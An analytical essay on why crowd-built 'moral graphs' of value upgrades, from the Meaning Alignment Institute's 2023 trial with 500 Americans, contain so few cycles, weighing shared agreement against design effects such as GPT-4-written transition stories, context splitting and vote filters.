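# Cycles and intransitivity in crowd-built graphs of value upgrades

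## How a crowd builds a graph of value upgrades, and what a cycle in it is

A moral graph is a network showing which values a group of people judges to be wiser than which others. Its points are values cards, each a short written statement of one value that lists what a person who holds it pays attention to when choosing. Its arrows are value upgrades. An arrow runs from one card to another when enough raters (the participants who judge the values) agree that a person who moved from the first value to the second became wiser. Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute published the design in August 2023 and the first such graph that October, with funding from OpenAI. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the finished procedure, called Moral Graph Elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They meant the graph as a target for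 training language models. A developer would train a model to act on the values that people had judged wisest for the situation.

When 500 Americans built the first graph, on subjects as divisive as abortion, its arrows almost never formed a cycle. A crowd with a shared sense of which values are wiser would produce such a graph, but so might a crowd without one, if the procedure that turns its judgments into arrows lets few cycles through. Before the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord wrote in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 design post, that a part of the graph without cycles has a clear "wisdom gradient", a direction on which participants roughly agree even when they vote for different values. They hoped cycles would be rare and would reveal groups that were defending their interests instead of asking what is wise. Whether either inference holds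 depends a good deal on how the arrows are made.

### From an interview to a values card

Each participant starts from a scenario, a message that someone might send to ChatGPT. The trial offered three: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old son who spends his time at the computer and refuses to do homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

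People usually answer such a question with rules, goals or slogans rather than values, and the chatbot works back from there. It can ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom the participant admires and what that person would look out for. Klingefjord and colleagues call the answers they want "attentional policies", meaning criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice. The chatbot is instructed to discard criteria that matter only as means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow some intimacy, but only the second criterion reflects what the person cares about. The remaining criteria go on a card, which the participant edits until satisfied. In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as a card.

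In one transcript, the participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When asked about a decision of her own, she recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant, how scared she had been, and how she had since learned to turn to the Bible for guidance. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", lists, among other things, situations in which a user's beliefs guide their decisions and the consequences of not following those beliefs. She accepted the card only for conversations with fellow Christians.

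The list of criteria makes it possible to tell whether two people hold the same value. In the short talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) used honesty as an example. One person who chooses to be honest checks whether the words feel right in the body, another whether a listener might take them to mean something stronger than intended, and a third whether the evidence supports the claim. These are different ways of acting, so each gets its own card.

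Sometimes several participants describe the same value in different words. To merge these duplicates, the system compares the criteria on each new card with those in a pool of accepted cards, first by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning and then by a prompt to a language model. The test is strict as written, since two cards match only if someone told to follow one would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other, and if both writers would put any remaining difference down to oversight. When the system finds a match, it shows the participant the existing card and asks how well it fits; 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Merging affects which cycles appear in the graph, because a cycle has to return to the same card. If the system merges too many cards, it can join chains that have no value in common, and if it merges too few, a real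 cycle may not close.

### From cards to arrows

Participants next see cards that other people wrote and pick the ones they think are wise for their scenario. They then compare values by reading transition stories, which are short first-person texts by GPT-4 about someone who used to live by one value and now lives by another. Unlike in ordinary voting, they are not asked which of two cards is better.

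GPT-4 picks out pairs of cards as likely versions of each other and writes the story for each pair in stages. It first states what both values were really about, then what became clearer about the old one, and then what has become of each of the old card's criteria. In the example from Klingefjord and colleagues, the old card is "Inspiring Discipline" and the new one is "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to keep to routines and follow role models, and often ended up exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that needed no willpower, the narrator concluded that curiosity leads to growth and achievement more sustainably than discipline does. Raters read the story next to the two cards and say whether the person in it became wiser. Each rater judges three such stories.

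Every story has a context, the kind of situation the arrow will apply to. The astronomy story's context is "When motivation is an issue", and another context in the graph is "When advising someone in distress". A language model derives these phrases from the scenario, and raters see them when they vote.

The published accounts of how votes become an arrow differ a little. The 2024 paper requires a majority of raters to agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context, and raters can answer only yes, no or not sure. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial report of October 2023, gives a fuller version. Raters could answer that moving from one value to the other was a gain in wisdom, that it was a loss, that the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, or that they were unsure. The institute discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point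 the other way or if the answers had high entropy.

Entropy, the second test, measures how evenly the answers spread over the options. It is the sum of each option's share of the votes multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the share's inverse. With four options, it is 0 bits when everyone answers alike and 2 bits when each option gets a quarter of the votes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 16 of 20 raters see a gain, 1 a loss, 1 a parallel concern, and 2 are unsure. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.0 bit. If instead 11 see a gain, 1 a loss, 4 a parallel concern, and 4 are unsure, it is 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.6 bits. Both votes have a majority, and in both nearly everyone who sees a direction sees the same one, but a strict enough limit on entropy would exclude the second. The institute's report gives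 no cut-off for either test and refers readers to the code.

The trial recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a service for online studies, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values cards and 100 arrows, with few judgments behind each arrow. The 500 participants judged three stories each, which makes 1,500 judgments, or an average of at most 15 per arrow. The actual average must be lower, because some judgments must have gone to pairs that never got an arrow.

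### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers one value "wiser" than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the first, the person no longer needs to choose by the second in that context. This typically happens for one of two reasons. The new value may clarify what was really important about the old one, which the philosopher Charles Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or it may balance the old value against other things that matter, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a more comprehensive value. In the 2023 design post, the relation is simply "more comprehensive", and an arrow means that it is enough to consider the newer value alone.

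Calling one value wiser than another in this sense means that it can stand in for the other, not that it is better liked or more important. The definition is relative to a person and a context, so strictly speaking it gives each rater their own order, if it gives an order at all. The arrows of the published graph summarize the judgments of many raters. Raters meet the definition mostly through the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the stories make it more likely, but do not guarantee, that a rater who answers yes means "wiser" in this sense.

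The definition of an upgrade orders some of the parenting cards but not others. Raters agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was an upgrade, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it. But they judged neither curiosity nor a third card, about fostering a healthy family environment, to be better than the other. Someone who gave up one of these for the other would have decided that something else mattered, rather than come to understand the old concern more fully. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus. The graph therefore has no arrow between the two cards, and more votes would not necessarily produce one.

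### Chains, cycles and missing arrows

Write A → B for "raters judged B wiser than A". Three properties of a graph are easy to confuse.

A relation is transitive if A → C whenever A → B and B → C. A directed cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to the value it started from, and a graph is acyclic if it contains none. A graph is complete if every two values have an arrow between them, in one direction or the other.

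A ranking needs transitivity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) starts from this premise. It has language models trade off pairs of moral violations against each other and checks whether their choices are consistent with each other. A ranking of the values could have produced the choices if they are transitive, but not otherwise. Even if they are transitive, what the values are ranked by remains open.

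If a relation is transitive and no value is wiser than itself, there are no cycles. Take A → B → C → A. By transitivity, the first two arrows give A → C, and that together with C → A gives A → A, so A would be wiser than itself. But a graph without cycles can still be intransitive, as the parenting cards can show. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters had also judged discipline to be wiser than a healthy family environment. The graph would then have a chain from family environment to discipline to curiosity. Raters saw no order between family environment and curiosity, so no arrow would run from the start of the chain to its end, and the chain would be intransitive without containing a cycle. Four arrangements of three values cover the possibilities that matter here.

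| Arrows among A, B and C | Transitive? | Acyclic? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, B → C, A → C | yes | yes | yes |
| A → B, B → C, nothing between A and C | no | yes | no |
| A → B, B → C, C → A | no | no | yes |
| A → B, nothing to or from C | yes | yes | no |

In the complete arrangements, the first two properties either both hold or both fail. If A → B and B → C, the remaining edge is either A → C, which makes the three values transitive, or C → A, which closes a cycle. We can tell a failure of transitivity among three values from a comparison that nobody made only if the values form a closed triad, meaning that raters have compared every pair of them.

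The trial graph's 85 cards form 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 pairs, so its 100 arrows join at most 2.8% of them. The graph doesn't show why an arrow is missing. Raters may never have seen a story about that pair, they may have found the two values parallel, as with curiosity and family environment, or they may have disagreed about the direction. The absence of cycles is therefore weak evidence of order, because nobody has looked for most of the possible arrows.

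The following example of a cycle, including its cards, is invented. The context is a friend who asks for advice about leaving a job.

Plain Speaking → Patient Listening → Practical Help → Plain Speaking

Someone who lives by Plain Speaking points out the flaws in a friend's plan. She realises that she wanted to be useful, and that she cannot tell which truths are useful until she has heard what the friend is afraid of, so she moves to Patient Listening. Later she notices that she was listening to lighten the friend's load, and that a list of people to call does this better, so she moves to Practical Help. Then she helps a friend carry out a bad plan, realises that no help is worth much if nobody says the plan is bad, and returns to Plain Speaking.

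Each of the three steps would make a decent transition story, and a rater could say yes to any of them in good faith. Together they conflict with the definition, at least on one reading. If each value covers everything the previous one covered, then all three cover the same ground and none is wiser than the others. But what the two values "were really about" changed at each step, from being useful, to relieving the friend, to not harming her. If the shared concern can change between comparisons, it doesn't follow that three good steps make an improvement overall.

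### Contexts and opposite arrows

The three invented arrows form a cycle only because they share a context. In the trial's format, an arrow consists of a context and two cards, and it applies only in that context. A person can consistently hold that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is an issue, and that discipline is wiser than curiosity when, to invent a case, a child is about to run into the road. A moral graph is therefore better thought of as many graphs, one for each context, that share the same points. Drawing all their arrows together can produce circles that exist in no single context, and these are not cycles in the relevant sense.

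Contexts are phrases from a language model, and two phrases can mean nearly the same thing. The 2024 paper gives "When advising someone in distress" as an example of a context; the institute's report gives "when the user is in distress". If both phrases had been in one graph, and raters had preferred one value under the first phrase and its rival under the second, there would strictly have been no conflict, but most readers would suspect that the raters had contradicted each other. Finer contexts therefore make it easier for a graph to be free of cycles.

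Because a story always involves two different cards, the shortest possible cycle within one context has two arrows, A → B and B → A. Both arrows can win a majority because raters judge individual stories instead of choosing between the two directions. A story about moving from A to B and a story about moving from B to A are separate texts, which may go to different people. Disagreement is easiest to see in such a pair because no third value is involved, and the institute's rule removes these contested pairs before they enter the graph.

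There are five possible explanations for why cycles do or don't appear in such a graph, and some of them can be true together. The first is that raters share an order of wisdom, so their arrows line up. The second is that the design would prevent most cycles whatever the raters believed, because GPT-4 picks the pairs and writes persuasive stories, and the rule discards contested votes. The third is that single raters are inconsistent, through inattention or because two values are too close to rank, which makes a cycle a kind of measurement error. The fourth is that raters who are each perfectly consistent can still produce a cycle when a majority settles every arrow separately, which is known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle. The fifth is that "wiser than" is not transitive, so a cycle of upgrades can accurately record how values relate to one another.

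## The case that raters share an order of wisdom

The simplest explanation for a moral graph with almost no cycles is that people largely agree on which values are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues hold a limited form of this view. They think that when one value improves on another, people of different politics can usually recognise the improvement once someone explains it, and that these improvements mostly point the same way. They do not think that everyone could rank all values from worst to best. They draw on two philosophers for the idea and on the 2023 trial for the evidence.

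### Improvement without a final standard

On Taylor's account, as Klingefjord and colleagues use it, one value can be better than another without a common standard for measuring both, such as the happiness each produces. To justify a move between two values, it is enough to show that the new one corrects an error or omission in the old one, so that many people would say that someone who made the move had learned something. Suppose a parent prizes a quiet, obedient child and then finds out that the child is quiet from fear. A Kantian and a hedonist can both see that the parent has learned something, without first settling which of them is right about the foundations of ethics.

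Chang's account deals with values that conflict. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later restatement of the institute's approach, gives the example of honesty and tact. A person torn between the two may find a third value, respect for the people in the conversation, that explains when and why each should come first. Someone guided by respect might tell a colleague in private that his talk was confusing, but keep quiet in front of his audience. Respect is more comprehensive because it contains the reasons for the other two.

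Both accounts give reason to expect few cycles. If every arrow stands for a corrected error, a person who followed a cycle would return to the first error they corrected. The parent who has understood why the child was quiet does not lose that understanding by learning something else. If instead B keeps what mattered in A, and C keeps what mattered in B, someone who has reached C has no reason to go back to A. This is the best argument for the view, because it derives the lack of cycles from what "wiser" means. If it is right, larger graphs and graphs from other countries should also have few cycles.

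The argument depends on gains accumulating, which neither account guarantees. A final standard would guarantee it, because if every value had a score and arrows always ran from lower scores to higher ones, no chain of arrows could return to its start. Without a standard, each arrow is justified separately, and the second correction in a chain may undo the first. The Meaning Alignment Institute came close to conceding this in its trial report. It hoped that a superintelligent AI could one day extend a moral graph with new values for humans to check, on the condition that a series of sound upgrades must not lead to "a biased or bizarre moral graph". That condition would be unnecessary if sound upgrades always produced a sound graph.

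### Why the institute expects conflicts to dissolve

The Meaning Alignment Institute suspects that surveys overstate how deeply people disagree about values. Its example is the World Values Survey, whose interviewers ask 60,000 people around the world whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." They never ask what ways of living faith or science makes possible for the respondent. The institute thinks answers to that question would probably overlap much more.

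Klingefjord and colleagues give three reasons why conflicts between values seldom remain after their procedure. The first, which they consider the most important, is that what looks like a value is often a slogan or a rule. "Talk to the local religious leader" may come from the idea that the girl in the abortion scenario should have wise mentors. "Her body, her choice" may come from the idea that people have to live with the decisions they make. Most people could accept both ideas.

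There is some evidence that participants recognise themselves in these translations. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to score how ideological each participant's first message was, then sorted the messages into three groups. Participants whose first message was very ideological were as likely as the others to say the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. But someone can endorse a card about wise mentors and still believe that abortion is murder. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for ChatGPT "despite having different views about abortion itself". It also admits in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. In those cases, the interview does not resolve the original conflict.

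The second reason is that people live in different circumstances. One person is single and lives in a city, another lives in a small town with a family of 12, and each has learned which values work in their own situation. If the two values apply in different contexts, they don't conflict.

The third is that, even when a conflict is real, both sides may be able to find a balancing value, which may show how to respect both values at once or may be a different value that gets closer to the root of the matter. When nobody finds one, as with curiosity and a healthy family environment, Klingefjord and colleagues leave out the arrow, and a model trained on the graph would have to use its own discretion. So the order that raters are supposed to share is partial, and the institute accepts its gaps.

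### What the trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues found one cycle in their graph of 100 arrows. They describe it only as small, and they ignored its arrows when working out which values had won. This looks like a striking amount of order, since they had chosen the scenarios to be divisive. How striking it is depends partly on how many cycles would arise by chance in such a sparse graph, and partly on how the institute chose its arrows. In its trial report, the institute says it made no arrows where there would be loops, which is hard to reconcile with finding even one cycle.

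The evidence on whether raters agreed about single arrows is more direct. The Meaning Alignment Institute had enough votes to consider 71 potential arrows and dropped 2 of them, or 2.8%, because raters disagreed about the direction. Klingefjord and colleagues later wrote, without giving a count, that they had to leave a conflict unresolved about 4% of the time. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Dropping 2 of 71 arrows leaves at most 69, but the published graph has 100, so the 71 cannot be all the arrows the institute considered for it.

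On either figure, raters seldom disagreed about direction, which is the strongest result in the view's favour. If raters had answered at random, or if each party had backed its own values, many more pairs would have had a substantial minority voting the other way. The result is weaker evidence if GPT-4's stories persuaded raters of the direction they described. Even complete agreement on single arrows is not agreement on an order, because raters who all say yes to A → B and to B → C have not said how A compares with C.

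The Meaning Alignment Institute searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values, but both judged the same third value to be wiser than the one they had voted for. It reports finding "many instances". This is what we would expect on Chang's account if the third value balances the other two.

The claim would mean more with a number showing how often a Republican and a Democrat moved to the same value rather than to different ones. One Republican and one Democrat are enough for an instance, so a popular card with several arrows pointing to it could produce many of them. The two starting values may also not have been in conflict, since the institute says that members of the two parties brought up only "slightly different" values in the interviews. The pattern consists of two arrows, A → C and B → C, that end at the same card without forming a chain,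 so it is not evidence about cycles or transitivity.

### How its authors read a cycle

In a 2023 design post that explained what it would conclude from a cycle, the Meaning Alignment Institute distinguished two uses of democracy. One is to find an outcome that balances many considerations and that no member of the group could be trusted to find alone. The other is to decide who wins and who loses. The institute designed its procedure for the first use and tried to keep the second out, for instance by asking which values are wise instead of which ones people want.

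The institute expected some people to get past these filters. If a question was really about power, each group would claim its own value was more comprehensive. Group A's answers would rank the values one way and group B's the other, creating a cycle. The institute proposed to "aggressively" undo the arrows involved, erase the related votes and leave the dispute to a procedure better suited to negotiation. Klingefjord and colleagues also expect questions that are "fundamentally about win-lose power dynamics" and have no balancing value to show up as cycles, and they say their process has "no answer" to them. A developer could train separate models for different people, or take a vote.

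If a cycle reflects a power struggle, it is not evidence against a shared order of wisdom, because the raters who produced it were not judging wisdom. But if every cycle counts as a power struggle by definition, no number of cycles could show that raters lack a shared order. Testing this view requires independent evidence of a power struggle, such as raters on the two sides belonging to groups with opposed interests. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such check for the one cycle they found.

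Power struggles also need not produce cycles. Suppose 70 of 100 raters belong to one group and 30 to another. Value P protects the larger group, Q protects the smaller one, and R is a compromise. The larger group thinks P is wiser than R and R is wiser than Q, and the smaller group thinks the reverse. If everyone judges every pair, the votes are as follows.

| Move | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
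| Q → R | 70 | 30 |
| R → P | 70 | 30 |
| Q → P | 70 | 30 |

These arrows are transitive, and they put the larger group's value on top. If 30% counts as a substantial minority, the rule against contested arrows might remove all three, but the conflict would then show up as missing arrows rather than as a cycle. A cycle could appear if different raters happened to judge different stories, so that each group decided some of the arrows. The Meaning Alignment Institute says its procedure should resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities", but looking for cycles would not reveal that kind of misuse here.

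### Whether transitivity holds for "one step"

The Meaning Alignment Institute needs transitivity because it wants to combine votes along a chain. It gave an example with three imaginary participants. Alice thinks that Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks that Carla's is wiser than hers. The institute argued that we could reasonably count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, because Alice has said that Betty is wise about this, and if Betty prefers Carla's value, "she ought to know". The institute thought this especially fair if the graph has no cycles.

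Klingefjord and colleagues combine votes this way to pick the winning values. They say in a footnote that this assumes some transitivity, which "seems to hold for at least one 'step'" but needs more research. Their evidence is a survey result of 89%, which they describe in two ways.

The 89% in the main text is the share of participants who agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. After the trial, they saw that value (Y) next to two neighbouring values from the finished graph, one that others had voted less wise (X) and one that others had voted wiser (Z). But people often find an outcome fair without agreeing with it, as many voters do when their candidate loses. Even a participant who meant to endorse the whole arrangement would have endorsed only X → Y and Y → Z. The researchers did not ask participants whether Z was wiser than X, although both were on the screen.

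In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as a measure of endorsement. They write that they asked participants whose value had lost whether they endorsed the winning, wiser value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. One of their examples is the branch of the graph about religion, where the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth", a card under which ChatGPT considers a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Agreeing with such a result is a stronger commitment than calling it fair, but it still concerns a single arrow, Y → Z, which other raters had already drawn.

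The appendix question could have tested transitivity if the winning value had been two arrows away from the participant's own, because participants would then have compared the two ends of a chain. But Klingefjord and colleagues refer readers back to the fairness question, in which participants saw only neighbouring values. Edelman and colleagues have since described the figure in a third way, writing that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair, but this doesn't compare the ends of a chain either.

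The survey suggests that people usually accept an arrow others have drawn from their own value to another. This is probably what the "one step" in the footnote means, and it matters for the institute's plan, since Alice has to trust Betty before anyone can pass Alice's vote on to Carla. But agreement between people about one comparison doesn't establish transitivity, which is a relation between three. To test transitivity, someone would have to ask Alice directly about Carla's value.

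Such a test would not be hard to run. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that participants thought helping a user find mentors or explore options was wiser than giving a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping the user think critically about them was better still. If the two upgrades share a context, researchers could write a story about someone who moves straight from the list to critical thinking and ask raters whether that person became wiser. If most said yes, the three values would be in order. If most called the values unrelated, the chain would be intransitive, and if most saw a loss of wisdom, it would form a cycle. A second trial of the same size would again yield 1,500 judgments, enough to test 100 chains with 15 raters each (own arithmetic).

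### Later work by the institute

After the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph, with 100 scenarios instead of 3 and participants from around the world. By 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on "a new, larger moral graph", but the institute does not appear to have published a larger graph built from human judgments.

That graph may have been synthetic. In *Wise AI*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data based on the same theories of moral learning, train a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as work in progress. In 2024 Edelman and Klingefjord released a trained model, *WiseLLama-8B*, and noted that it had no accompanying paper. If a language model supplied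 the judgments in the synthetic graph, a lack of cycles there would show that the model is consistent but would be little evidence about whether people share an order.

The evidence that raters share an order of wisdom still comes from one sample of 500 Americans and three scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether it can work for larger and more diverse populations.

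## The case that the design keeps cycles out

Several steps of the 2023 procedure can remove cycles without bringing people closer to agreement. Some act before anyone votes, and others act on the votes.

### Which values raters compare

Raters judged stories about only a small part of the 3,570 possible pairs of cards. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to sort the cards into clusters of values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and GPT-4 wrote stories about pairs from the same cluster. They do not report how large the clusters were. As a hypothetical example, 17 clusters of 5 cards would contain 10 pairs each, or 170 in all, and raters would never see the other 95% of pairs.

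Clustering helps prevent cycles like the invented one about a friend's job, in which the shared concern changed at every step. If all the values in a cluster serve the same concern, raters always judge which of two values serves it better, and their answers should roughly follow a single scale. The comparisons that could complete a cycle are more often between values with different concerns, which the prompt is less likely to propose. The clusters cannot have been very tight, though, because raters did compare curiosity with a healthy family environment and found neither better.

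Clustering also creates more chances for cycles, because it packs the arrows into small groups of cards. Three cards are then more likely to have an arrow between every pair, and each such closed triad could be a cycle. Clustering alone is therefore a poor explanation of why the graph has so few cycles.

The system also chose which stories each participant rated, showing them the three closest in meaning to their own card. Someone whose card was about scripture, for example, would mostly judge stories about faith. This is sensible if people judge best what they know, but the people most likely to reject an arrow may never have voted on it. The cycles that the Meaning Alignment Institute expected from power struggles can appear only if the opposed groups vote on the same part of the graph.

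### Stories that argue for one direction

The chain of questions behind each story assumes that the two values share something and that the new one improves on the old. No question in the chain, as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, lets GPT-4 conclude that the move was a mistake. They say they designed the stories to make the moves seem like plausible gains in wisdom.

A plausible story in the opposite direction is often easy to write. In the astronomy story, discipline exhausts the narrator and curiosity brings hours of happy reading. Another story could have a narrator who followed curiosity from one hobby to the next, finished nothing, and finally got a sense of achievement from practising the piano every morning. Many raters who said yes to the first story might say yes to this one too.

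If raters would accept both a story and its reverse, the direction of the arrow would depend on which one GPT-4 wrote. The published accounts describe one story for each pair and do not mention routinely testing the reverse. Suppose that 85% of raters would say yes to any plausible story, in either direction. A majority of 15 raters would then accept a given story more than 99.9% of the time (own arithmetic), and its reverse just as often. Nearly every story would become an arrow, and the graph would show GPT-4's ordering of the values. It would contain a cycle only if GPT-4 had proposed one, for example by writing stories from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The near absence of cycles would then measure GPT-4's consistency.

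A stable leaning would be enough to make GPT-4 that consistent, even without a theory of wisdom. In the upgrades the Meaning Alignment Institute reports, raters preferred igniting a child's curiosity over disciplining the child, helping a confused person engage with their confusion over helping them follow their intuition, and helping someone think critically over giving them a list of viewpoints. In each case, the wiser value has ChatGPT do more to draw out the person's own interest or thinking. Ranking these cards on that single scale would order them without cycles. Many Americans may well share this leaning, but we might also expect it from a model trained to be a helpful assistant, and the finished graph would look the same either way.

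The institute considered one hidden scale, generality. If arrows always ran from specific cards to more general ones, they could never form a cycle, because no card is more general than itself. The institute argues that this pattern is unlikely because the same interview process produces every card at roughly the same level of detail. It has no comparable argument about other leanings the model might have.

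Klingefjord and colleagues call susceptibility to model bias an "obvious drawback" of their method. They say more work is needed to determine how far a convincing story can sway participants, and they suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from users' chats. The Meaning Alignment Institute raised the same problem about superintelligent AI. The institute would let such a system extend the graph only if it could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary moves between values. The trial also depended on GPT-4 meeting this condition, but the institute reports no test of whether it did.

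### Smaller graphs

Contexts reduce the number of cycles because arrows from different contexts cannot form a cycle together. Klingefjord and colleagues report winning values for two contexts in each of the three scenarios, which suggests that the graph had at least six contexts. If it had exactly six, and arrows were spread over them evenly and at random, the second and third arrows of a potential three-arrow cycle would each have a 1 in 6 chance of landing in the same context as the first. The cycle would then survive only 1 time in 36 (own arithmetic). The real effect must be weaker, since arrows between related cards tend to come from the same scenario and often from the same context.

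Klingefjord and colleagues do not say whether they looked for cycles in the whole graph, with all its contexts combined, or in each context separately. Finding only one cycle is more impressive if they searched the whole graph, because separate searches could miss cycles that span several contexts.

### What the filters remove

Removing any one arrow breaks a cycle, and a filter for agreement removes the most disputed arrow first. As an invented example, suppose 15 raters judge each of three stories.

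| Story | Gain | Loss | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| B → C | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| C → A | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Under simple majority rule, these votes make a cycle. The rule against contested arrows would probably remove the third arrow, because a third of the raters saw a loss. That would leave a chain from A to B to C, with C at the top, although 9 of 15 raters thought that moving from C to A was a gain in wisdom. The published graph would not show that the filter had turned a cycle into an intransitive chain. If the threshold were strict enough and each rater were consistent, three values could not form a cycle.

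The entropy test removes different pairs, those on which raters' answers are scattered, including pairs that some raters see as an upgrade and many others see as parallel concerns. These pairs will often join the unlike values at the two ends of a chain, so the test tends to keep chains from closing into cycles.

According to the published figures, though, the direction filter did little, removing only 2 of the Meaning Alignment Institute's 71 potential arrows. Two more arrows could have closed a few cycles in a graph with 100 arrows, but probably not many. The institute does not say how many arrows it lost to the entropy test or to a shortage of votes. Unless those numbers are large, the design must have had its main influence earlier, when GPT-4 chose the pairs and wrote the stories.

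### Two accounts of the same trial

The October 2023 trial report and the 2024 paper describe the same 500 participants but differ on almost every detail that affects cycles.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | gain, loss, unrelated or parallel, unsure | yes, no, not sure |
| Rule for an arrow | few votes for the opposite direction, and low entropy | a majority agrees |
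| Number of arrows | 71 candidates with enough votes, 2 dropped | 100 in the graph, about 4% omitted |
| Cycles | no arrow "where there would be loops in the graph" | one small cycle, its arrows ignored in picking winners |

The answer options matter because a plain "no" is ambiguous. Suppose 9 of 15 raters say yes to a story and 6 say no. A majority rule would make an arrow, but under the 2023 rule the result depends on what the 6 meant. If they saw a loss of wisdom, 40% of raters want the arrow reversed, and the rule removes it. If they saw parallel concerns, nobody disputes the direction, and the entropy is only 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits out of a possible 2, so the arrow might stay. The institute could not have distinguished these two votes if raters could answer only yes, no or not sure. The paper may simply summarize the fuller procedure in the report.

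The number of arrows may differ because one count used a simple majority rule and the other a strict one. A simple majority would admit more arrows, but it would also be more likely to let a cycle through. Or the 71 may cover only the pairs with the most votes. If the paper's 100 arrows are what remained after omitting 4%, there were about 104 candidates (own arithmetic), which suggests that the second count started from a larger set.

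Whether the design keeps cycles out depends mostly on what the institute meant by loops. It describes the 2 arrows it dropped as "bidirectional", so a loop may just be a pair of arrows running both ways between two cards. Longer cycles could then stay in the graph, and the paper's single cycle would be a real count. Or the institute may have kept every arrow in the graph and ignored cycles only when it picked the winning values, as the paper describes, and the count would be real in that case too. But if the software refused any arrow that would close a cycle, the graph could not contain cycles, and their absence would not be evidence about the raters. The important number would then be how many arrows the software refused, which neither document gives. The result would also depend on timing, because the software would refuse whichever arrow of a potential cycle was last to collect enough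 votes.

The institute wrote that its repository held the code and an export of the graph's data, which could settle these questions, but searches in October 2026 found neither.

### How little each vote can show

Each arrow gets at most about 15 votes on average, so the result is unreliable when opinion is close. Suppose 60% of the population thinks B is wiser than A and 40% thinks the opposite. In a random sample of 15 people, the majority gets the direction wrong if 7 or fewer side with the 60%. The probability that exactly k people do so is C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), and summing this from k = 0 to 7 gives about 21%. This chance of error falls quickly as agreement grows (own arithmetic).

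| Share of the population favouring a direction | Chance that a majority of 15 points the other way |
|---|---|
| 60% | 21% |
| 70% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.4% |

Errors like these create cycles. Suppose the population prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A, each by 60% to 40%, and a separate group of 15 people votes on each pair. Each group's majority matches the population's preference with a probability of about 0.79. A cycle appears if only the vote on A and C goes wrong, which has a probability of 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 13%. A cycle in the opposite direction appears if only the vote on A and C goes right, which adds 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 4%. So about 17% of such triads would be circular even though the population's order is transitive.

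Thin voting therefore makes the lack of cycles harder to explain if opinion was often close, but it probably wasn't. Suppose the institute dropped any arrow that more than a fifth of raters opposed, a cut-off invented for this example. A pair on which opinion splits 60 to 40 would then pass in the right direction about 9% of the time, pass in the wrong direction 0.2% of the time, and otherwise produce no arrow. If there had been many such pairs, the institute would have dropped far more than 2 of 71. Most votes must have been lopsided, as we would expect if raters share an order, but also if they accept nearly any plausible story.

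The votes are even weaker evidence about whether individual raters are consistent. Detecting a cycle of three values in one rater's judgments requires that rater's judgment on all three pairs, and each rater gave only three judgments. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 arrows out of 100. If, for illustration, 10 of those sets formed closed triads, a rater with three random arrows would get one about 0.006% of the time, and the expected number of such raters out of 500 would be 0.03. Raters saw stories matched to their concerns, not random ones, which would raise the figure. But even if matching made a closed triad 100 times as likely, only about 3 of the 500 raters could have contradicted themselves in this way.

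### What raters could refuse

The design let raters say no or not sure, and some evidently did, since no arrow joins curiosity and a healthy family environment. Raters were also selective in the previous step, when they picked wise values from cards that other people had written. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own scenario and 38.3% of those written for other scenarios, and take the match as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations. The match could also mean that participants paid little attention to the scenario, but people who approve of everything would have chosen far more than 38%.

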